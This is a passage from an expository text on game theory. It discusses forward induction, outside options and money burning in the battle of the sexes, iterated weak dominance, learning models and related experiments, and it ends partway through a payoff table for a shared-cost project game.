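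The option has this effect only if it is worth the right amount to player 1:

| Value of the option to player 1 | What deletion does | Player 1's payoffs in the remaining equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/4 | Removes T | 3, 1 or 3/4 |
| Between 3/4 and 1 | Nothing | 3, 1 or the option |
| Between 1 and 3 | Removes B, then R, then T | 3 |
| Above 3 | Removes M and B | The option |

An option worth less than 3/4 is irrelevant because player 1 can guarantee herself 3/4 by playing M with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. If the option is worth 0.9, she might decline it to play either action, so player 2 cannot infer from her entry which one she will play. Player 2's payoff from the option does not matter in any of these cases, because he gets it whatever he had planned to do.

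Backward induction can reach the same result from a different tree. Suppose player 1 has an extra plan, X, which takes the option with probability 3/4 and otherwise plays M. She could already produce X by randomizing, so the reduced normal form stays the same. X gives both players 2.25 if player 2 plays L and 1.5 if he plays R. Now suppose she first decides whether to take the option outright and, if she declines, chooses among M, B and X without player 2 seeing her choice. In that later game, X strictly dominates B. L is then better than R for player 2 against both M and X, and M is player 1's best reply to L. The later game therefore has only one equilibrium, (M, L), which gives player 1 a payoff of 3, so she declines the option.

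Hillas and Kohlberg carry out this construction for a game in which the players disagree about which match is better. They report that invariance and backward induction together gave the forward-induction result in every example they examined. So keeping the equilibria with T means giving up either backward induction or invariance, and Selten would give up invariance.

### The same subgame after different histories

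Forward induction implies that how people should play a game can depend on how they came to play it. Kohlberg and Mertens accepted this, describing the play leading to a subgame as "a very specific form of preplay communication" (quoted in Hauk and Hurkens, 1999, *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*). Harsanyi and Selten instead require subgame consistency, which means players should treat identical subgames identically, however the subgames arise.

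The two views lead to the same outcome in the 3/1 game, since Harsanyi and Selten would choose the equilibrium with a payoff of 3 even without the option. They lead to different outcomes in an example from van Damme's 1991 survey. Chance gives one of two players an outside option that yields 2 to each of them. If that player declines it, they play the battle of the sexes, with payoffs of (3, 1) if they match on player 1's favourite and (1, 3) if they match on player 2's. In the only stable outcome, whoever has the option declines it and gets 3, so the players play the same subgame in opposite ways depending on who had the option. Subgame consistency requires them to play it the same way in both cases. Harsanyi and Selten would have them play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 3/4, so the player with the option would take it.

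A player can also send such a signal without an explicit outside option, by giving up a payoff. Suppose the players meet in the battle of the sexes twice and expect to match on player 1's favourite both times, which gives player 2 a total of 2. If he plays for his own favourite in the first round, they fail to match and he gets 0. Giving in afterwards would leave him with a total of at most 1, less than the 2 he expected, so player 1 should conclude that he will insist again. She then does best to give way, and he finishes with 3. Van Damme concludes that matching on player 1's favourite twice is not stable, but that taking turns is.

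### An equilibrium that deletion misses

Deletion settled the 3/1 game because the option dominated one of the plans to enter. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game with an option worth (5, 4), which the first section used to compare dominance with backward induction, it dominates neither:

| | C | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **BU** | 0, 0 | 8, 5 | 6, 3 |
| **BD** | 7, 6 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |

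Deletion cannot start here, although backward induction rules out the equilibria with T. Player 2's payoffs also give a reason to reject these equilibria, which all require him to mix L and C. Player 1 would earn at least 6 from BU if player 2 never played C, and at least 6 from BD if he never played L. But no belief about what an entrant will do makes both L and C best replies. Player 2 is indifferent between them only if he gives BU a probability of 6/11, and each then earns him about 2.73, while R earns 3.

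An equal mixture of L and C earns player 2 2.5 against BU and 3 against BD. R earns 3 against both and ties against T, so it weakly dominates the mixture even though it dominates neither L nor C. Player 2 can therefore improve any plan that uses both L and C by moving equal weight from each to R. Admissibility applied to mixed strategies thus rules out the equilibria with T. Iterated deletion does not rule them out because it removes only pure strategies, and both L and C are sensible when played alone.

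### Van Damme's condition

In *Stable equilibria and forward induction* (1989), van Damme proposed a stronger form of forward induction for generic two-player games in which one player chooses between an outside option and a further game. Suppose that exactly one viable equilibrium of the further game gives her a higher payoff than the option. (What counts as viable depends on the theory; it might mean that the equilibrium is itself stable.) Then, according to van Damme, the only plausible outcome is that she chooses the further game and they play that equilibrium.

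The condition gives the same answer as deletion in the 3/1 game, where only (M, L) pays player 1 more than 2. Van Damme also gave a game in which it differs from stability:

| | C | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **BU** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **BD** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

The game after entry has three equilibria. In one, the players choose U and L and get 3 each. In the other two, player 2 plays C half the time and either L or R the other half, and player 1 gets only 1.5. By van Damme's condition, player 1 should enter and play U.

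Stability also allows her to take the option. T is a best reply whenever player 2 plays C with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A mixture of L and C can be sensible here, unlike in the previous game, because if an entrant is twice as likely to play U as D, L and C each earn player 2 a payoff of 2, and R earns him only 1.

Suppose player 1 enters by mistake one time in a hundred, and nine in ten of these mistakes lead to BU. BU is then too likely relative to BD for player 2 to be willing to mix L and C. But if he plays C with probability 2/3, BD earns player 1 exactly 2, the same as the option, so she can play BD on purpose about 0.35 percent of the time. This brings the ratio of BU to BD back to two to one. If most of her mistakes lead to BD instead, player 2 plays C with probability 1/3 and player 1 adds a little BU. In the 3/1 game she cannot offset her mistakes, because the plan she would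 have to add is strictly dominated.

Player 2 can also mix C with R instead of with L, so the game has two separate stable sets in which player 1 takes the option. Van Damme wrote in 1991 that he did not know whether Mertens's revised definition would satisfy his condition. Hillas and Kohlberg used this game to show that it does not. The Mertens-stable sets include one in which player 2 plays L and C with probabilities anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and another in which he does the same with C and R.

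### Is taking the option self-enforcing?

Hillas and Kohlberg defend the outcome in which player 1 takes the option. She may be unsure whether player 2 would respond to entry with L or C, and for some probabilities the option is the best she can do. In the equilibrium where he would play L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, entering with BD gives her the same payoff as the option, whereas entering with BU gives her 1 less. If she enters anyway, player 2 has no reason to conclude that she chose BU, so van Damme's inference fails.

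They concede that this mostly restates the fact that the outcome satisfies Kohlberg and Mertens's original version of forward induction. They also note that van Damme called outcomes that fail his condition implausible but did not say that they fail to be self-enforcing. This difference matters because his condition assumes more than rationality. As Hauk and Hurkens describe it, player 2 must believe that player 1 will enter only if she expects more than the option, and that she will then play a Nash equilibrium of the game that follows. In the 3/1 game, player 2 needs to believe only that player 1 would not choose a plan worth at most 1 over a sure 2. In van Damme's game, BD could earn her 3, so rationality alone does not rule it out.

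In his 1991 survey, van Damme suggests a setting in which the stronger assumption is natural. Player 2 is unsure which of two conventions is in force, one in which player 1 takes the option and one in which she enters and they play the equilibrium with a payoff of 3. If he has to move, he concludes that the second convention is in force. This argument is persuasive if those are the only two possibilities, but Hillas and Kohlberg ask whether the first convention could survive on its own, when a player may depart from it for any reason.

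Hauk and Hurkens find a further problem when the equilibrium that player 1 prefers is mixed. In one of their examples, the option gives her 37.5 and the best equilibrium of the further game gives her about 37.7. In that equilibrium, player 2 plays each of three columns with probability 1/3. He is indifferent among the columns, but they give player 1 about 25, 22.7 and 65.3 when she plays her equilibrium strategy. Even if her entry convinces player 2 that she will play this equilibrium, he has no reason to choose the third column as often as she needs him to. Hauk and Hurkens would therefore apply the condition only if every best reply by player 2 gives player 1 more than the option does.

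Even with this restriction, none of the stability concepts that Hauk and Hurkens examine always satisfies the condition. Hyperstability rules out the option in van Damme's game, but they construct another game in which it does not. In their game, the option gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and only one equilibrium of the further game, a mixed one worth 4, gives her more. That equilibrium has index −1, so the component with the option must have index +2. Because this index is nonzero, the component contains a hyperstable set.

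The condition fits better with Swinkels's (1992) equilibrium evolutionarily stable set, a concept from evolutionary game theory. A small group of newcomers cannot move a population out of such a set by playing best replies to the population that includes them. In van Damme's game, suppose that player 1 takes the option while player 2 would play L with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. BU is then as good as the option. If a few newcomers play BU and a few others play L, the additional L players make BU strictly better than the option, and L is the best reply to BU. The newcomers therefore move the population away from the option.

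Hauk and Hurkens prove that this happens generally in the restricted class of games, provided that the equilibrium player 1 prefers is evolutionarily stable in Swinkels's sense. Some games have no evolutionarily stable set of this kind, even when payoffs are generic. The result also concerns populations that drift, not two people trying to interpret one unexpected move.

### Experiments with outside options

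An outside option could change how people play either because they follow the deletion argument or because the option draws their attention to one of the equilibria. Laboratory evidence supports the attention explanation more, although the results are mixed.

The 3/1 game would be a poor test of forward induction, since most people would probably play for 3 even without the outside option. Van Damme describes an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which pairs could coordinate on payoffs of 90, 50 or 10 cents each. When the experimenters recommended the 10-cent equilibrium, 47 of the 60 subjects played for 90 instead, and only one of the 30 pairs followed the recommendation. Most tests of forward induction therefore place the option before a game in which neither equilibrium is better for both players.

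Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, gave one of the two players an outside option. The option changed how subjects played, but the researchers found "only limited support" for forward induction. They attributed part of the effect to a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The players' positions are otherwise symmetric, and offering the option to only one of them breaks the symmetry in that player's favour.

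The two explanations give different predictions when the option is small. If the equilibria are worth 3 and 1 to the player with the option, deletion favours the better one only when the option is worth between 1 and 3. But *The Power of an Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point* (Shahriar, 2011) reports that, in earlier experiments, this player's preferred equilibrium became focal even when the option was worth less than either equilibrium. A player who declines such an option might plan to play either one, so deletion cannot explain the effect in that case, though it could still contribute when the option is larger.

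Shahriar also raised reciprocity as a possible motive. In the earlier experiments, the second player earned less from the option than from the equilibrium that the first player preferred, so he might have played his part in that equilibrium to reward the first player for entering. The deletion argument leaves out this motive because it does not depend on what the option pays the second player.

Other results are more favourable to forward induction. Shahriar (2014), in *An Experimental Test of the Robustness and the Power of Forward Induction*, varied the payoff asymmetries, let further asymmetries arise during play, and concluded that the prediction was robust. Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, cite several earlier experiments that also support it. But in one experiment they describe, subjects reached the forward-induction outcome both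 when a dominance argument supported it and when forward induction made no prediction. In another, forward induction predicted well only when it coincided with a simple dominance argument.

How experimenters present the game also affects how subjects play. Balkenborg and Nagel mention two experiments in which forward induction predicted well when subjects saw the game as a tree but poorly when they saw the normal form. The deletions are the same in both forms, and for Kohlberg and Mertens the two describe the same strategic problem. Seeing someone decline an option seems to influence people more than seeing a row of equal payoffs.

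Balkenborg and Nagel's own experiment set deletion against an outcome that was already prominent. Selten designed the game, in which two players divide 12 points and player 1 sometimes has an outside option worth (7, 4):

| | Player 2 chooses 9–3 | Player 2 chooses 6–6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the option** | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |
| **Enter, choose 9–3** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter, choose 6–6** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

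Player 1 can earn at most 6 by entering and choosing the equal division, so the outside option, which gives 7, strictly dominates that strategy. Once that strategy is deleted, player 2's choice of 6–6 is weakly dominated, and once that is deleted too, so is taking the option. Only the 9–3 division remains. However, the equal division is the natural focal point of the game after entry and also risk-dominates the 9–3 equilibrium. If the players expect the equal division after entry, player 1 should take the 7, as Harsanyi and Selten's theory recommends.

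The experiment took place in Bonn in 1989 and 1990, with 154 students in 13 sessions. Subjects kept the same role throughout a session and were matched at random each round with someone in the other role. The outside option was available in each round with probability one half, so the same people played the division game with and without it. They saw the game as a tree on a computer screen but learned the payoffs only when the experiment began, so they had to learn the strategic problem by playing.

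With the option available, subjects hardly ever reached the 9–3 division, and play agreed much better with Harsanyi and Selten's solution. Uncertainty about player 2's choice gives player 1 a reason to take the option. She should enter and choose 9–3 only if she thinks he will choose it too with probability above 7/9. If she thinks his two choices are equally likely, she expects 4.5 from it and should take the 7. But uncertainty alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because, as Balkenborg and Nagel point out, it should also have made forward induction fail in experiments with the symmetric battle of the sexes, where forward induction predicted play well. With payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3) and an option worth 2, for example, a player who thought her opponent's choices equally likely would expect only 1.5 from entering.

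Balkenborg and Nagel think that fairness makes the difference. A player 1 who cares enough about equality may prefer 6–6 to the outside option, which gives her 7 and player 2 only 4. For her, entering and choosing 6–6 is not dominated, so the deletion argument fails at its first step. If player 2 knows that some people have this preference, he may even take entry as a sign that player 1 wants the equal division. Balkenborg and Nagel found an equilibrium in which fair-minded players enter to share equally. It requires four steps of reasoning, one more than the deletion argument, and fitted the data less well than an equilibrium in which everyone takes the outside option.

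## The option to burn money before play

An outside option helps player 1 because she gives up a payoff by turning it down. She can also create such a sacrifice herself. Suppose that she and player 2 play the battle of the sexes from the previous section, in which the two matches pay (3, 1) and (1, 3). Before they choose, player 1 may burn money by publicly destroying one unit of her own payoff. Iterated weak dominance implies that having this option gets her the payoff of 3, even though she burns nothing.

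Van Damme gave an example of this kind in 1989. Ben-Porath and Dekel independently found the same effect in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992) and proved a general result.

Player 1 can keep her money (K) or burn one unit (B), and then play her own favourite (U) or player 2's (D). Player 2 can play L, which matches U, or R, which matches D. His plans have two letters, the first for his choice if she keeps the money and the second for his choice if she burns it.

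| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KU** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **KD** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **BU** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **BD** | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

The game has four equilibrium outcomes, and backward induction rules out none of them. In three of them, player 1 keeps her money, and the players match on her favourite, match on his, or mix and earn 3/4 each. In the fourth, she burns a unit and they match on her favourite, with payoffs (2, 1), because she expects only 1 if she doesn't burn.

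### Five rounds of deletion

| Round | Deleted | Reason | What the players must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BD | It earns at most 0, while playing KU with probability 1/4 and KD with probability 3/4 guarantees 3/4 | Nothing about each other; player 1 only has to be rational |
| 2 | LR, RR | With BD gone, L is the better reply to burning | Player 2 rules out BD but thinks BU possible |
| 3 | KD | It earns at most 1, while BU now guarantees 2 | Player 1 believes that player 2 reasons as in round 2 |
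| 4 | RL | With KD gone, L is the better reply to keeping | Player 2 believes that player 1 reasons as in round 3, and thinks KU possible |
| 5 | BU | It earns 2, while KU now earns 3 | Player 1 believes that player 2 reasons as in round 4 |

Only (KU, LL) remains, with payoffs of (3, 1). After the second round, the game has the same structure as the outside-option game of the previous section:

| | LL | RL |
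|---|---|---|
| **KU** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **KD** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **BU** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

Player 1 is now certain to get 2 if she burns money, so burning works like an option worth 2. If she keeps her money instead, player 2 concludes that she hopes for more than 2, which she can get only by playing U. He treats her keeping the money as a signal because she could have burned it.

The argument works if the amount *b* that she can burn is between 1/4 and 2. Burning *b* and then playing D is irrational only if the most it can earn her, 1 − *b*, is no more than the 3/4 she can guarantee herself. Burning and then playing U earns her at most 3 − *b*, which must exceed the 1 she could get from KD. If she can burn only 0.1, she might sensibly do so and still play D, so deletion removes nothing.

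### The general result

Ben-Porath and Dekel consider any finite two-player game in which player 1 strictly prefers one outcome to all others and player 2's strategy in that outcome is his only best reply to hers. Player 1 can burn any whole multiple of a small amount *ε*, which must be less than the gap between her best and second-best payoffs. Repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, always removing all of a player's at once, leaves a single outcome, in which player 1 burns nothing and gets her highest payoff. Stability gives the same result.

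Player 1 may need a choice of several amounts to burn, even when both players want the same outcome. In one example, the players get 90 each by matching on the first action, 72 each by matching on the second, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 can guarantee herself 40 by mixing. To make burning followed by the second action irrational, a single amount would have to be at least 32, since 72 − 32 = 40. But burning 32 leaves her at most 58 from the first action, less than the 72 she might get by keeping her money and playing the second, so the deletions stop.

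With several amounts available, she can work down from the largest. Suppose she can burn any multiple of 10:

| Amount burned | Most she can get from the second action | What she can already guarantee | Guarantee once player 2 expects the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
| 20 | 52 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| 0 | 72 | 80 | 90 |

At each step, player 1's second action earns her less than she can already guarantee, so player 2 must expect her to take the first. His reply to that amount raises her guarantee by 10, which is enough for the next step. The general proof has the same structure. The argument is also demanding for the players, because each additional amount adds rounds in which they must reason about each other's reasoning.

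Other wasteful actions can play the same role as burning money. Ben-Porath and Dekel give an example with a worker who knows whether he is worth 1 or 2 to a firm. He first chooses how much education to get, which lowers his payoff without making him more productive. He and the firm then simultaneously name a wage, in steps of 0.1, and he gets the job if the firm offers at least what he asks. A test that combines weak dominance with a version of the Intuitive Criterion leaves one outcome, in which the less productive worker gets no education and earns 0.9, and the more productive one gets one unit and earns 1.9. The option to get more education signals both the worker's worth and the wage he will demand, so he captures almost the whole surplus.

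### When both players can burn

If only one player can burn money, the outcome the theory predicts favours that player. Ben-Porath and Dekel ask how a player would acquire this exclusive right, since both players could usually hurt themselves.

Van Damme showed that if both players in the battle of the sexes can burn money simultaneously, every stable outcome involves some burning, whereas no money is burned when only one player has the option. To see why both having it leads to burning, suppose the players expect no burning and a match on player 1's favourite, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1. If he unexpectedly burns one unit and then plays L, he gets at most 0. Player 1 should therefore conclude that he will play R, and her best reply is D. Burning thus raises his payoff from 1 to 2. Player 1 can upset a match on player 2's favourite in the same way.

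Simultaneous burning can cause trouble even when the players agree on the best outcome. Consider a stag hunt that pays (9, 9) if both players choose the first action, (6, 6) if both choose the second, and (0, 7) or (7, 0) if they mismatch, where only player 1 can burn 1.5. If she burns and plays the second action, she earns at most 5.5, less than the 6 she can guarantee without burning. Player 2 therefore expects her to play the first action after burning and matches it, which earns her 7.5. Since the second action earns her at most 7 without burning, she plays the first action then too, and the players reach (9, 9).

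If both players can burn 1.5, each has eight plans, and Ben-Porath and Dekel find that deletion removes only one plan for each player. In one surviving outcome, both burn and then play the second pair of actions, for 4.5 each. Each player had expected cooperation only if she burned and the other did not.

If the players burn in turn before the battle of the sexes, whoever burns last gets their favourite outcome. The chance to burn in reply can also remove the advantage of an outside option. In a version where the equilibria pay (5, 1) and (1, 5) and player 1 can first take an option worth 2, under deletion she normally enters and gets 5. If player 2 can burn 2 after she enters, her entry no longer commits her to U in every case, because she might plan to play U if he does nothing and D if he burns. Burning and then playing L would leave him with at most −1, so burning shows that he will play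 R. By the same reasoning as before, he gets his favourite outcome without burning, so player 1 does better to take the option.

Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling a future action is problematic in practice. Signalling a fact about oneself, as in the Beer–Quiche game, avoids this problem because the receiver cannot change the fact by objecting.

### What burning would mean if it happened

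The last round of deletion creates a difficulty for the earlier ones. Player 1 is supposed to keep her money because player 2 would respond with L, knowing that she could have burned a unit and obtained 2. But if the argument is correct, a rational player never burns. Van Damme objects that burning would then show that player 1 is irrational, or at least that she has not followed the argument. It is unclear why player 2 should still expect her to play U after she burns.

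If player 2 expects KU, the payoffs alone do not determine how he should respond to an unexpected burning, because which mistake seems more likely depends on the response player 1 expects. If she expects L, BU lowers her payoff by only 1 and BD lowers it by 4, so BU seems the more likely mistake and L is the right response. If she expects R, BU lowers her payoff by 4 and BD lowers it by 3, so BD seems more likely and R is the right response.

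Van Damme notes that the stable set contains both (KU, LL) and (KU, LR), so stability allows player 2 to respond to burning with either L or R. KD and BU are inferior replies at every equilibrium in the set, so one may delete them. BD is then the only remaining plan that involves burning, and R is player 2's better reply to it. The outcome is still (3, 1), because KU is player 1's best reply to both LL and LR. Stability thus supports the outcome of the deletion argument, but not its claim about how player 2 would respond to burning.

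### Including and excluding the same strategies

The difficulty is not peculiar to burning money. Weak dominance assumes that a player considers every opposing strategy possible, while iteration requires her to rule some of them out. Larry Samuelson identified this conflict in 1992, in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*. A small game shows the problem:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
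| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T weakly dominates B, so player 1 should avoid B if she thinks player 2 might play R. If player 2 is sure that she will avoid B, he plays L. But if she is sure that he will play L, T and B both give her 1, so she has no reason to avoid B. Player 2 then cannot rule out B, so he might play R, which again gives her a reason to avoid B. Iterated weak dominance deletes B and then R, leaving (T, L), but it does not check whether the reason for deleting B still holds once R is deleted.

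Samuelson asked what follows if it is common knowledge that nobody plays weakly dominated strategies. One formal version requires each player to consider possible exactly those strategies of the other that are admissible (not weakly dominated) given what the other considers possible. No pair of strategy sets satisfies this condition in the game above. Samuelson concluded that common knowledge of admissibility is not equivalent to iterated weak dominance and is impossible in some games.

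In the burning game, exactly one pair of sets satisfies the condition. Player 2 considers only KU possible, and player 1 considers both LL and LR possible. This again supports the outcome (3, 1) but does not determine how player 2 would respond to burning.

A related oddity is that a more powerful deletion rule can end up deleting less, because deleting one player's strategy can remove the other player's reason to prefer one strategy to another. Apt (2007), in *Relative Strength of Strategy Elimination Procedures*, gives a game that reduces to a single outcome if a strategy can be deleted only when a pure strategy dominates it. If domination by a mixed strategy also counts, the analyst can delete one more row at the start. That row was player 2's only reason to prefer one of his columns to another, so without it the deletions stop at a two-by-two game.

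Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) resolve the conflict by letting players rank their hypotheses about their opponents. A player considers her main hypothesis infinitely more likely than her second, and so on down the ranking, and she uses the lower ones only to break ties. She can therefore exclude a strategy from her main hypothesis but include it in a lower one. She "assumes" that her opponent is rational if she considers everything consistent with his rationality infinitely more likely than everything else. In the small game, player 1 mainly expects L but allows for R, so she chooses T. Player 2 mainly expects T and plays L.

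In the burning game, player 2 can rank player 1's strategies from most to least plausible as KU, BU, KD, BD. If he sees her burn a unit, he rules out KU and KD, which leaves BU as the most plausible. He therefore responds with L, as round 2 requires.

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler prove that each further level of assumed rationality corresponds to one more round of deletion, provided that the model includes every belief the players might hold. The five rounds of the burning game therefore need rationality and four levels of assumptions about it. Any finite number of rounds can be justified in this way. However, they also show that if beliefs in such a model vary continuously with a player's type, the infinitely many levels cannot all hold together unless the players are indifferent among all outcomes.

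If the model includes fewer beliefs, the players can still assume each other's rationality at every level, but other outcomes become possible. Suppose everyone expects player 2 to get his way, whether or not player 1 burns money. Burning is then irrational for player 1 whether she follows it with U or D, so player 2 can consider BD more likely than BU and still assume that she is rational. He plans to respond to burning with R, she plays KD, and the payoffs are (1, 3). The deletion argument therefore requires player 2 to consider it possible that player 1 believes burning would work.

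### One round of weak dominance

Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg proposed a more cautious procedure in 1990. It deletes all weakly dominated strategies in one round, then repeatedly deletes only strictly dominated ones. Tilman Börgers showed in 1994 that the surviving strategies are those players might choose when it is almost common knowledge that they are rational and rule out none of their opponents' strategies.

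In the burning game, the procedure stops after the first round. BD is the only weakly dominated strategy at the start. After it is deleted, KU is still a best reply to LL, KD to RR, and BU to RL. For player 2, LL and LR are both best replies to KU, and RL and RR are both best replies to KD. No remaining strategy is therefore strictly dominated, and all four equilibrium outcomes survive.

Near-certainty that player 1 is rational is not enough to justify L after she burns a unit. Suppose player 2 assigns probabilities of 98.8 percent to KD, 1 percent to BD and 0.2 percent to BU. He is nearly certain that she is rational, but if she burns a unit, BD is five times as likely as BU. R then earns him 2.5 on average and L only about 0.17. To justify L, he would have to think BU more than three times as likely as BD. Iterated weak dominance assumes that irrational play is negligible even compared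 with other very unlikely events.

### Can players learn to ignore dominated strategies?

People might also learn from experience how others behave, and so come to play as if they had followed the deletions. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) studies whether this happens. In the model, each role in a game is filled by a large population. In every period, people are matched at random with strangers, play, and normally see how the game ended. They are rational, start with beliefs that exclude nothing, and update them with experience. Inexperienced players replace old ones, who leave. Clark and colleagues look for steady states that can persist when people live long and are patient enough to experiment.

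They find that learning does not in general support iterated weak dominance or forward induction. One reason is that a dominated strategy can be a cheap experiment, as in this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **In2** | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |
| **In1** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Out strictly dominates In1. Without In1, L weakly dominates R, and player 1 then chooses In2. But a newcomer in the role of player 1 doesn't know how people in the other role respond to entry, and she learns nothing about this by staying out. In1 and In2 give her the same information. In1 always gives her 1 less than Out, while In2 gives her 5 less than Out if she meets R, so she prefers to experiment with In1 if she thinks the probability of L is below 4/7. People in the role of player 2 then observe that entrants choose In1, and they respond with R. Newcomers learn that they do worse by entering, and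 they stay out from then on.

If player 1 is treated as choosing her whole plan at the start, the burning game satisfies the sufficient conditions that Clark and colleagues give for such outcomes to persist. Suppose the convention is (KD, RR), which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. A newcomer who wonders whether burning would help can test it with BU or BD. If she thinks L is less likely than 1/4, BD has the higher expected payoff of the two, although it is strictly dominated. Player 2s who see someone burn money then usually see her play D, so R is the best response and the convention persists. The conditions also hold for (BU, RL), so a population could go on burning money indefinitely. Clark and colleagues construct the initial beliefs that these results require, so the results show only that such outcomes can persist under learning, not that they are likely to.

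A lack of data can have the same effect in games with three players. In another of their examples, nobody uses the dominated strategy, even as an experiment, but the third player can learn this only when the first and second players both enter. The second player rarely gets to move and so has little reason to experiment. Most people in the third role therefore never see the evidence that would correct their initial belief, and they keep responding as if the dominated strategy were being played.

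Better information does not fully restore the deletion argument. If everyone sees the complete strategies of the people they meet, long-lived players do satisfy the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, but not necessarily iterated weak dominance. Clark and colleagues show this with the following game:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **C** | −10, 0 | −10, 1 |

Deleting C, then Y, then B leaves (A, X). But suppose everyone in the first role plays B because they expect Y. People in the second role see only B, against which X and Y do equally well. They learn that A and C are both rare, but not which is rarer, so if they started out thinking C ten times as likely as A, they still think so and go on playing Y.

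In signalling games such as Beer–Quiche, by contrast, learning models and strategic stability give similar predictions. The sender in these games has no reason to experiment with a dominated message.

### Experiments on burning money

The theory predicts that player 1 gets her favourite outcome and never burns money. If players rarely burn money, that is weak evidence for the theory, since people who see no use in burning wouldn't do it either. The more informative test is whether the unused option changes how the players coordinate.

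Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, compared a burning game with a control in which the first player chose between two identical copies of the game that followed. Her choice in the control could not signal anything, because it had no effect on payoffs. Players burned money only about 6 percent of the time. The first player gained an advantage only when subjects saw the game as a tree rather than in normal form, and she gained a similar advantage in the control. Moving first seems to have made her preferred equilibrium stand out, whether or not she could burn money.

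A later experiment in Wrocław was designed to make the reasoning easier. The 96 students played in groups of six and chose between a large and a small set of geometric figures, each worth money. If two players chose different sets, the one with the large set got 7 figures and the other got 5. If they chose the same set, one player always got 4 and the other got 3 or 1. After 16 practice rounds, they played 16 rounds in which the player who always got 4 when the sets matched first chose between two versions of the game, one of which paid her one figure less. In the control, she picked a version without knowing which key selected which, so any burning was accidental.

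First movers burned a figure in 37.5 percent of rounds. Those who did so on purpose were more likely to then choose the large set, and their opponents were more likely to give way. Both effects were much weaker when the burning was accidental. The experimenters also recorded the eye movements of a small group of second movers. In 62.5 percent of rounds where the first mover had chosen deliberately, these players looked at the version she had rejected, compared with only 14.1 percent of rounds where chance had decided. People thus seem able to follow the first two rounds of deletion, in which burning signals an intention to insist on the large set.

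The later steps of the deletion argument, which imply that keeping the money sends the same signal as burning it, predicted play much less accurately. When first movers chose to keep the money, the players reached the first mover's favourite outcome in only 11.7 percent of rounds, compared with 7.9 percent in the control. They reached her least favourite in 50 percent, compared with 60.5 percent in the control and 41.5 percent in the practice rounds where nobody could burn. The experimenters suggest that if people read burning as a sign that a player will insist, they may read a refusal to burn as a sign that she will give way, which is the opposite of what the deletion argument predicts.

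Other experiments also suggest that the option's effect depends on confidence in the other player. Beck and colleagues found in 2013 that the option to burn money did not raise the payoffs of those who had it, whether they used it or not. In a 2017 experiment by Blume and colleagues, burning worked when players could also say what they intended to do, but they burned far less often once it became slightly more expensive.

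## Paying for a shared project

Deletion left a single outcome in the game with an outside option and in the game with money burning. When two people must share the cost of a project, deletion removes most of the pure equilibria but leaves several.

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two players. Each pledges a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's pledge. If the pledges add up to at least 10, a collector takes them, pays for the project and keeps any excess. If they fall short, he returns them and the project does not go ahead. A player who pledges *a* therefore earns 8 − *a* if the project goes ahead and 0 if it does not. Neither player would pay for the project alone, but together they can gain 6.

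When a project is about to fail, player 1 can rescue it by raising her pledge to make up the difference. If player 2 has pledged *b*, she then pays 10 − *b* and earns *b* − 2, so the rescue is worthwhile only if he has pledged at least 3. The project therefore fails in a pure equilibrium exactly when both pledges are 2 or less. If it succeeds in equilibrium, the pledges add up to exactly 10, since otherwise someone could pledge less, and nobody pledges more than 8. This gives 16 pure equilibria:

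| Pledges | Number | Result | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player pledges 0, 1 or 2 | 9 | The project fails | Removes them in round 2 |
| (2, 8) and (8, 2) | 2 | It succeeds, but one player gains nothing | Removes them in round 1 |
| (3, 7), (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4), (7, 3) | 5 | It succeeds and both players gain | Leaves them |

### Two rounds of deletion

A pledge of 10 always loses 2, a pledge of 9 loses 1 unless the opponent pledges 0, and a pledge of 8 always earns 0. A pledge of 7 never loses anything and earns 1 whenever the opponent pledges at least 3, so it weakly dominates the other three. No other pledge can be eliminated at this stage. Even a pledge of 0 is the best reply to an opponent who pledges the full 10.

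Once neither player can pledge more than 7, a pledge of 2 or less is certain to fail. A pledge of 3 at least succeeds against 7, so it weakly dominates 0, 1 and 2. Deleting these removes all nine equilibria in which the project fails and leaves the following game:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 4, 1 |
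| **5** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **6** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
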